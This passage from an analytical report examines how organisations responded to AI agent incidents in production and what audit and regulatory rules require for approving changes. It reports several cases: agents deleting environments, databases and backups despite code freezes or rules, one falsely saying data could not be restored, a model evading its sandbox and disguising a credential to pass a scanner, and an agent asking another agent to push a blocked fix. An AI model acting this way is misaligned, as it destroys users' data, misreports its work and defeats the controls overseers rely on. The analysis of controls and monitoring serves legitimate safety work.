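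Requiring a person to approve an AI tool's proposals would not have prevented this outage, because a person had accepted the advice and acted on it. A second engineer might have prevented it by recognising that the wiki was out of date, so requiring two reviewers is at least a sensible response. But Treadwell called the new practices temporary and promised longer-term safeguards that would include fixed rules and AI agents. If Amazon kept to its schedule, the two-reviewer rule expired around June.

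### AWS and the Kiro agent

In an earlier disruption at AWS, an agent made the change itself. In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, failed for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China. The Financial Times reported that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make certain changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

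In a February 2026 response, Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role (the set of permissions attached to an account). It says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. According to Geo News' *Behind Amazon's service outages*, the engineer involved had permission to deploy changes without a further check.

Amazon's account of the role mostly explains why a deletion was possible, while the newspaper's account mostly explains why one happened. A person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but might have looked for a less drastic repair first. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the role, and the newspaper relied partly on unnamed employees. One of them, whom The Stack quotes from the newspaper's report, said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and called the outages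 "small but entirely foreseeable".

TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that AWS told a reporter Kiro asks for authorisation by default. If the employee is right, the engineers had either switched those requests off or agreed to them in advance. Even with the default on, Kiro would have asked the engineer using it, so nobody independent would have reviewed the deletion.

Amazon says it then added "numerous safeguards", but it names only one, "mandatory peer review for production access". This could mean that a colleague must review each change before it reaches production, which would be an approval gate, or that a colleague reviews only the request for access, which would be a tighter permission rule. Under the second reading, once a colleague had approved an engineer's access, the engineer's agent could still delete an environment without asking anybody. The Stack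 also questioned whether the phrase covered production access for agents.

Amazon and the Financial Times also disagree about whether there was a second incident. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but the newspaper reported in March that Amazon had said the second incident had no effect on a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements could be true if an agent disrupted an internal system.

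### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells an agent that builds and runs applications from a user's written instructions. In July 2025 the agent deleted live data belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, during a code freeze, when nothing is supposed to change. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that Lemkin had given the agent clear instructions and it did not ask for confirmation.

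The agent could do this because Replit used one database for previews, testing and production at the time, as heise online's *Artificial intelligence* explains. The freeze was an instruction to the agent, and nothing outside the agent enforced it. An approval gate would probably have prevented the deletion, because Lemkin had just told the agent to change nothing and would have had good reason to refuse.

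The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he then recovered it himself, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin later said that real data had gone but that the application was a demonstration, and that he had lost about 100 hours of work.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did not dispute the deletion and said it should never have been possible. He announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode that lets users talk to the agent without risking their code. It's not entirely clear whether the incident prompted the separation. Heise online says Replit had already started rolling it out, but Tom's Hardware describes a team working through the weekend on fixes, which suggests the work began after Lemkin's complaint.

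For new applications, developers now have to move database changes into production themselves, according to Digital Watch. This is much like an approval gate, because the agent's change doesn't affect live data until a person acts. But the same developer can request a change and move it into production, so there is no separation of duties. Replit also planned to have the agent help with these moves, which could turn the developer's step into another request to approve without checking.

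### A deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. Its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives an unusually detailed account:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a mismatch between credentials.
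2. It searched for another credential and found a key in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the key to add and remove web addresses.
3. The key also gave full access to the programming interface of Railway, the company that hosted the database.
4. The agent used the key to delete a storage volume, apparently on the assumption that this would affect only staging.
5. The volume held the production data and its backups, so both disappeared within nine seconds.

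Cursor and PocketOS both had written rules against destructive actions, but Railway's interface accepted the agent's command without requiring confirmation. PocketOS's separate staging environment was not enough to protect production, because the agent had a key that worked in both.

Crane blames Railway and Cursor and says he has contacted lawyers, so his account isn't neutral. He also emphasizes a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken, which is weak evidence. But Railway confirms the most important facts. Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog that the agent found a long-lived key on disk and used an older part of the interface that deleted volumes immediately. Railway's web dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo the same deletion.

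Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to every deletion. Crane had instead asked for a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as approval by text message. Abdelwahab doesn't explain why Railway chose a delay, but he points out that automated deployment scripts rely on the interface carrying out commands immediately. A confirmation step would make those scripts wait for a person, whereas a delayed deletion lets them continue.

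The delay was probably also the better protection in this case. The agent's command identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, so a reviewer could easily have made the same assumption as the agent and approved the deletion. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have given him enough time. The same delay would not have saved the finance team's database in the earlier example, because nobody noticed that loss for over a week.

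Railway has done less about the key itself. In the company forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, sungkhum asked what Railway planned to change, and other users replied that they still wanted keys with narrower rights. According to a summary of Abdelwahab's post on daily.dev, Railway is making it easier to limit keys, and its connection for agents uses short-lived keys with limited rights. An agent that finds an old key can still delete a volume, although the owner has two days to recover it.

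### OpenAI's pause and return

OpenAI is the only one of these companies to have explained why it did not rely on approval of individual actions. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes limited internal use of a model designed to work without supervision for very long periods. In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to an internal chat channel. The model also had a public benchmark's instructions, which asked for results on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a way around its sandbox's restrictions, then opened a public pull request. In another case, the model disguised a credential to get past a security scanner that had blocked it.

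These incidents, which were not outages, show why it can be hard to control such an agent one step at a time. The model got around the controls the company had in place. OpenAI says that each step in a long task can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the result, and that a model can learn an approval system's blind spots. Asking a person to approve more steps would not solve either problem.

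OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests, and trained the model to keep following instructions over long tasks. It then restored limited access with a program that monitors the whole session. If the program detects signs that the model is evading a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. The user therefore makes this decision only after the program detects something suspicious, possibly when several steps have already taken effect.

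To test the monitoring, OpenAI reran a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. It says the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, though it gives no number, and it rated all the missed ones low severity. One missed command would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop if it hadn't timed out, and might then have been rated more severe. OpenAI also says it has seen no serious evasion since it restored access, but that covers only several weeks and no outsider has checked it.

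In August, OpenAI took further measures as its newer models approached a higher level of cybersecurity capability. These included stronger isolation for untrusted code, tighter network restrictions and fewer permanent privileges, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Like the earlier measures, these restrict what a model can reach but don't require a person to approve each action.

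### How the responses compare

| Incident | Approval by a person | Narrower permissions | Test separated from production | Recovery or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon retail, March 2026 | Reportedly two reviewers for each change to about 335 systems, for 90 days | None reported | None reported | Reportedly automated reliability checks |
| AWS, December 2025 | Possibly, through "peer review for production access" | Possibly, through the same measure | None reported | Other safeguards, not named |
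| Replit, July 2025 | Developers move database changes to production | Planning-only mode | Yes | Better rollback |
| PocketOS, April 2026 (Railway's response) | No | Reportedly working on limits for keys | Staging already existed | 48 hours to undo any deletion |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Only when monitoring pauses a session | Limited access | None reported | Monitoring of whole sessions |

At most two of the five responses required approval from a second person. Both were at Amazon. The evidence for one comes from leaked documents, and the other may only be a review of who gets access. If approval by the same developer counts, Replit's manual step raises the total to at most three. Replit and OpenAI clearly narrowed what their agents could do, and AWS and Railway may have done so too. Only Replit separated test from production. Replit and Railway both made deletions easier to reverse.

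The pattern depends partly on which company was responding. Amazon runs its own retail site and employs engineers who can review each other's changes. Replit and Railway sell to customers whose databases they don't know, and their own staff could hardly approve each customer's deletion. The two companies can add a confirmation step, a delay or a restriction to the product, and a delay or restriction works even if the customer isn't paying attention. PocketOS might have been a better test of whether users of agents add approval, but Crane wrote his account a day or two after the deletion, and it describes recovery work, not new rules for his own engineers.

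Most of the changes also addressed the specific weakness that the incident exposed. Replit split a shared database, Railway closed the gap between its dashboard and its API, and OpenAI began monitoring sequences of actions after single-action checks had failed. This seems to describe the five cases better than the claim that organisations add approval after an incident. However, Amazon accounts for two of the five, so the comparison covers only four companies.

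### Which incidents become public

Collecting more public incidents would not solve the problem, because the public cases are not typical. The Amazon cases became public through leaks to a newspaper. Lemkin and Crane posted publicly about their losses, which gave their suppliers a strong reason to announce a fix. If a company's agent damages an internal system and the company restores a backup and changes nothing else, it has no reason to tell anyone.

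This can distort the results considerably. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents damage production systems at 200 organisations, and that 40 then add approval, 60 make some other change and 100 change nothing. If one in ten incidents becomes public at the organisations that changed something, but only one in a hundred at the others, outsiders hear of 11 cases. Of those 11 organisations, four (36%) added approval and one (9%) changed nothing, while the true shares are 20% and 50%.

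Incident databases have the same problem because they mostly collect cases the press has already covered. Their entries can also repeat early reports that were later corrected. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, describes significant data loss, but Railway later said that the customer had all its data back. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* covers the AWS disruption more carefully, with both the reported account and Amazon's denial.

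Failures that an approval gate prevented are even less visible. If an engineer refuses an agent's request to delete a database, nothing breaks and there is usually nothing to report. The public record is therefore a poor guide to how well approval works, because it contains many more cases where approval was missing or failed than cases where approval worked.

Even complete incident records would not show that incidents cause organisations to add approval, because some organisations would have added it anyway, to satisfy an auditor or because they were giving agents more access. Researchers would need to follow similar organisations with and without incidents over the same period and compare how many added approval. They would also need to check again some months later, since a rule like Amazon's two-reviewer requirement may last only 90 days.

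## Audit rules, law and internal risk teams

Many organisations had to approve changes to production systems long before they used agents. The requirement can come from an audit of the company's accounts, a contract with a card company, a customer who wants a security report, or a financial regulator. These rules apply no matter who or what makes the change, so they cover changes made by agents. They are less clear about whether the approver has to be a person.

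### Company accounts under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 applies to companies that file annual reports with the US securities regulator. Management must assess the company's internal control over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor must also give an opinion on it. Although the Act does not mention software changes, auditors check how a company controls them, because it can hardly vouch for its revenue figure if somebody could make unauthorised changes to the program that calculates it.

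Audit firm BDO's guidance, *Artificial Intelligence: IT Audit Considerations*, lists program change as one of four traditional areas of IT control, alongside user access, computer operations and program development. BDO says AI does not require new areas, but companies may have to extend existing controls to agents, particularly those that act with little human intervention. Amendments to US audit standards, published in the Federal Register (2024), also put more emphasis on controls over information technology.

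Suppose an agent changes how an invoicing program rounds discounts. At the end of the year, the auditor picks 25 changes from a list of all changes to the program and asks who authorised and tested each one. If the agent's change is among them, the company can show a colleague's approval or, if the change was pre-approved, the original authorisation and evidence that this change met its conditions. The Act doesn't rule out pre-approval, although an auditor might object if the pre-approved type covered changes with very different risks.

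An automated reviewer is harder to fit into audit rules. The main guidance comes from COSO, a committee of accounting bodies. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* describes COSO's framework as the most commonly used for evaluating these controls. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) says the framework does not prescribe a particular technology. According to BDO, COSO's key question is whether management relies on the AI, meaning that it uses the AI's output to perform a control without sufficiently repeating or independently validating the work.

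A release manager who approves the rounding change because a model rated it safe is relying on the model in this sense, unlike one who reads the change and reruns the tests. BDO says IT controls matter much more when there is reliance. The auditor would then probably want to know who can alter the model's instructions and what happens when the supplier updates it. Replacing a human approver with a model may therefore save review time but add a new system to the audit.

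### Payment card data

PCI DSS is the security standard for organisations that store, process or transmit payment card data. Card companies and banks impose it through their contracts, though it is not a law. Its rule on changes to production systems, reproduced in WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.1*, requires a company's procedures to include the reason for each change, its security impact, tests, a way to recover from failure and "documented change approval by authorized parties". The standard doesn't mention AI by name, as the former assessor jcmunera points out in *AI and PCI DSS*.

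The PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains the standard, has since addressed agents in its *AI Principles*. The document says that AI systems should not give management-level approvals because they cannot accept responsibility. They may advise the person who approves a change and carry out the change afterwards. The council also says that the whole chain from writing software to deploying it should not run without a person. It calls the document guidance, so ignoring it would not automatically break the standard. But a company that let a model alone approve its production changes would have to justify to an assessor why it went against the council's advice.

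The council is less strict about approval in advance. In its example of AI systems that install security patches, a responsible person could approve each machine separately or give one blanket approval, depending on the risk analysis. An agent may act before anyone approves to contain an attack, for instance by cutting a machine off from the network. The council warns that attackers might exploit this. If an agent isolates any server that shows signs of intrusion, an attacker could fake those signs on a shop's payment server and stop the shop from taking card payments.

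### SOC 2 reports for customers

SOC 2 is a type of audit report that service companies, such as cloud software suppliers, commission to show customers how they protect data. No general law requires one, but a customer may ask for it before signing a contract. Under the SOC 2 criterion on changes, quoted in KirkpatrickPrice's *SOC 2 Academy*, a company authorises, tests, approves and implements changes to its infrastructure, data, software and procedures. One of the accompanying "points of focus", reproduced in Cloudaware's *CC8.1-8 Approves System Changes*, describes a process for approving changes before implementation. Neither passage requires the approver to be a person.

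Audit firms differ on how strictly they treat the points of focus. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* calls the 2022 revisions new requirements and says companies should make sure nobody can approve or test their own work. On that reading, an agent that writes both a change and its tests could be a problem even if a person approves the result. But AAFCPAs (2023) says a company need not address every point of focus to satisfy a criterion. Scalr's *Can AI agents change infrastructure and stay compliant* is the strictest of the three, calling for a named human approver who did not write the change. Scalr sells infrastructure management software, and this is its interpretation, not the wording of the criterion.

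Auditors test whether a company follows its own description of its controls, so the wording of that description matters a lot. If it requires a second engineer to approve every pull request, a merge that only a model approved is an exception. If it allows an automated reviewer for low-risk changes, the auditor has to judge whether that reviewer is an adequate control.

Practitioners do not seem to have settled whether a company can pass a SOC 2 audit if some types of change have no human approver. RK, in *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, asked other users of the compliance software Vanta whether anyone had done this. RK also wanted to stop Vanta's automated tests from constantly flagging such merges as failures. Software like this can push a company towards human approval even where the criterion does not require it.

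### Financial firms in the EU

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which is unrelated to the DORA research programme, binds banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial firms in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) supplies the detailed rules, and its Article 17 covers all changes to software, hardware, systems and security settings. According to an introductory paragraph, changes carry risks "regardless of their scale", so the rules cover even a one-line change to a connection limit.

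Article 17 requires firms to keep the functions that approve changes independent of those that request and implement them. Firms must also prepare a way to abort or recover from each change. In an emergency, they may approve a change after making it. The European Commission's *ICT project and change management* (2024), the article for smaller firms under a simplified framework, also requires a documented procedure for changes.

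Article 17 refers to functions rather than people, so a firm could argue that its risk department satisfies it by approving a type of change in advance. The firm could also try to argue that an automated reviewer is the approving function. That argument would fail if the engineers who request changes could rewrite the reviewer's instructions, because the reviewer would not be independent of them. Even if the risk department controlled the reviewer, a supervisor might insist that a person approve changes, and the article doesn't settle whether one must.

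It is also unclear how separate the functions have to be. GitHub does not count developers' approval of work they asked its agent to do, so the approver must be a different person, but may be on the same team. If a bank interprets "functions" as departments, it needs approval from outside the team, which the DORA research programme found slows delivery.

The same regulation requires firms to limit shared accounts as far as possible and to keep users identifiable at all times. Many organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey ran agents under shared accounts. An EU financial firm that did the same would struggle to show which agent had made a change, and perhaps also who had asked for it.

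### Who or what may approve

| Rule | Whom it binds | Must a person approve? | Could a pre-approved change satisfy it? | Could an automated reviewer alone satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Companies that file annual reports with the US securities regulator | The Act does not say | Probably, with evidence that each change met the conditions | Unsettled, and the reviewer would itself need controls |
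| PCI DSS, requirement 6.5.1 | Organisations that handle payment card data | The standard says "authorized parties", and the guidance expects a responsible person | Yes, according to the guidance, if the risk analysis supports it | No, according to the guidance |
| SOC 2, criterion CC8.1 | Service companies that commission a report | The criterion does not say | Probably, if the company describes its control that way | Unsettled |
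| Digital Operational Resilience Act, Article 17 of the detailed rules | Financial firms in the EU | An independent function must approve, and the text does not say it must be a person | Probably, if an independent function approved the type | Unsettled |

The "probably" entries are interpretations of the texts, not rulings by an auditor or regulator. They suggest that having some authorisation on record matters more under these rules than having a person decide on each change. A company could comply with several of the rules and still let agents make most changes without a new decision.

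An audit can also miss changes that skipped approval. If 10% of the changes to the invoicing program had skipped it, the chance that a random sample of 25 would include at least one of them would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. If only 2% had skipped it, the chance would be about 40%. A program that compares every deployment with the approval records would be more likely to find them, as long as the deployment and approval records were both complete.

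Auditors have begun to ask about agents that work together. PwC's *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* asks whether companies check separation of duties along the whole chain of a transaction or only within each system. For example, one agent might request a database change in the ticketing system and another might approve it in the deployment system. Because the agents use different accounts, a check within either system would show no problem, even if both were working for the same engineer. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), a US auditors' organisation, also warns that AI tools are changing how companies route and review work, and what the evidence looks like.

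### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight, applies only to high-risk AI systems. Few agents that operate software belong to that category, so the article does not require human approval of what most of them do.

The Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly by its intended purpose, such as selecting job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness or marking exams. The listed purpose closest to software operations is serving as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure. An introductory paragraph describes these components as protecting physical infrastructure or people's health and safety, and gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. It excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. An agent that restarts web servers or raises connection limits would therefore not normally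 qualify, even at a large cloud company.

An agent does not become high-risk merely because it edits the code of a high-risk credit-scoring system. The provider must make sure the system still complies after the edit, which is a good reason to review the change. But Article 14 covers human oversight of the scoring system in use, not approval of changes to its code.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, notice when they are trusting it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. It does not generally require a person to approve each action. The exception is certain remote biometric identification systems, where two people must confirm a result before anyone acts on it. An agent with after-the-fact review and a reliable stop button could in principle meet the other requirements.

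The duties also do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Article 14 therefore explains very little of the approval that operations teams require today.

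### Security and compliance teams as blockers

Outside rules usually reach engineers through a company's own security, compliance and legal teams. Caylent, which sells cloud services built on AWS, published a survey in August 2026 that asked about these teams' influence. The research firm Censuswide questioned 200 senior leaders for the survey, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in the United States and Canada. The figures below come from Caylent's *98% of Enterprise Leaders Would Let AI Agents Run Production* (2026) and Redmond Channel Partner's *Enterprise AI Agents Move Into Production, Putting Guardrails in the Spotlight*.

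| Subject | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Current use | Agents run autonomously in production | 59.5% |
| Future use | Would allow autonomous production changes under some conditions | 98% |
| | No conditions would make them acceptable | 2% |
| Speeding up adoption | Guardrails matter at least as much as more intelligent models | 83% |
| Internal blockers | Security | 54.5% |
| | Compliance and risk | 48% |
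| | Legal and procurement | 34.5% |
| | Engineers | 16% |
| AI-written code | Accountability for bugs and security flaws is the top concern | 36% |
| Preferred response to an incident | The agent alerts, and a person decides on the fix | 30.5% |
| | The agent attempts a fix, and a person can override it | 23.5% |
| | The agent handles everything, and people review it afterwards | 8.5% |

The 59.5% appears to combine two answers. In the sample, 36% of respondents ran agents within defined guardrails in production, and 23.5% had agents "broadly deployed across engineering and operations workflows". Redmond Channel Partner presents the 36% as a share of those already running agents, but both figures are almost certainly shares of the whole sample, because they add up to exactly 59.5%. The second answer, as reported, does not establish that the agents act without approval.

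Many of these agents may not change code or settings. Only 43% of respondents were evaluating, piloting or deploying agents that write and commit code autonomously, and 48% were doing so for agents that propose infrastructure changes. If all respondents answered these questions, at least 16.5% said they had autonomous agents in production but were not even evaluating agents that commit code. Their agents might instead run tests or respond to incidents, the two most common uses.

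The 98% includes everyone except the four people who said that no conditions would be enough. It does not measure adoption, because a respondent's organisation may never meet the conditions. For example, a bank's technology chief might accept autonomous changes if the bank could log every action, reverse any change within a minute and prove both to its regulator. That answer counts towards the 98% even if the bank can do none of these things and its agents change nothing in production.

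Some respondents may also have had approval in mind as a condition. Redmond Channel Partner lists approval gates among the guardrails respondents wanted, and Caylent's chief technology officer, Randall Hunt, speaks of people rapidly approving what agents do. An agent that waits for such approval isn't making the change autonomously in the usual sense. Respondents were much more cautious in their answers about incidents, which were also more specific. Only 8.5% preferred to leave everything to the agent and review it later. The three published answers add up to 62.5%, so more than a third of respondents must have chosen something else.

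Caylent's full report describes security scanning, audit trails and rollback as "preconditions" for wider use of AI agents, according to *Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Hinges on Guardrails, Caylent Finds* (Millares, 2026). Caylent could profit from that conclusion, since companies without these safeguards may hire a firm like Caylent to build them.

The answers about blockers are decent evidence that leaders see security and compliance staff as a bigger obstacle than engineers, but they don't show what those staff asked for. A security team can refuse an agent altogether, give it read-only access or require a person to approve its changes, and only the last creates an approval workflow. The respondents were also senior leaders, who may hear about a formal objection from compliance more often than about an engineer who quietly avoids the agent.

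### A security team that reduced human review

Internal risk teams can also make human approval less common. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the company's security staff helped to automate reviews after human reviewers became a bottleneck. The company divides its code by risk, lets several specialised agents review changes, and reserves human review for "regulated or truly critical code".

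The security team introduces each new automated reviewer in stages. At first the reviewer only posts comments, which a person has to approve. The team also tries to slip malicious changes past it. Once the reviewer can approve changes, the company logs every approval with its reasons, and people check a sample that favours riskier changes. This resembles pre-approval with later review, and auditors can test the logged approvals.

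It is hard to tell how many changes a person still approves individually. Clinton says engineers own "final approval", but also says human review is for regulated or critical code. Intercom, a customer service software company, automatically approves 19% of its pull requests, according to the article. Its deployments doubled while downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35%, although this does not show that automatic approval caused the improvement. Anthropic sells the models that do this work, so it has an interest in presenting automated review as safe.

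Clinton also reports a case like the one PwC warns about. Anthropic's incident agent could read production logs, write documents and post messages, but it could not deploy a fix. After a model upgrade, it messaged a second agent that could write code and asked it to push the fix. A human review gate stopped the change. The incident agent's permissions worked as intended, but they did not cover what it could get another agent to do.

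### Whether regulated firms use approval more

None of the surveys covered here compares how often regulated and unregulated firms require approval for agents' production changes, and the published Caylent results have no breakdown by sector. Regulated firms probably require some form of authorisation more often, because their auditors and supervisors ask for it. It is much less certain that they more often have a person decide on each change.

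The closest survey evidence compares kinds of work, not sectors. G2's interviewees were much more likely to want human approval for sensitive or regulated work than for work in general. Anthropic's policy follows the same pattern within one company. Both suggest that regulation makes human approval more likely, but sensitive work would probably get more review even without regulation.

A simple comparison of sectors could mislead in either direction. Many software companies outside regulated industries have SOC 2 reports, so they also need an approval process that satisfies an auditor. The FCA's review found that financial firms with more legacy technology make a larger share of their changes as emergencies, and the EU rules let firms approve such changes afterwards. A bank where 20% of changes are emergencies could therefore comply fully while approving only 80% in advance.

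Cautious firms may also have fewer agent changes to approve. A bank that gives its agents read-only access and has engineers make every change could truthfully report in a survey that it has no approval workflow for agents. A retailer whose agents restart servers after an engineer clicks Approve would report having one, although its agents have more freedom than the bank's.

Comparing systems within the same company would avoid some of these problems. A retailer's payment servers must meet PCI DSS, while the servers that host its recipe pages may not have to if they are properly separated from the payment servers. If the same engineers use the same agent on both, researchers could count how many of its changes waited for a person's approval on each. They would still need to account for mistakes on payment servers being more serious, perhaps by including other critical systems that the standard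 doesn't cover, such as the one that schedules deliveries.
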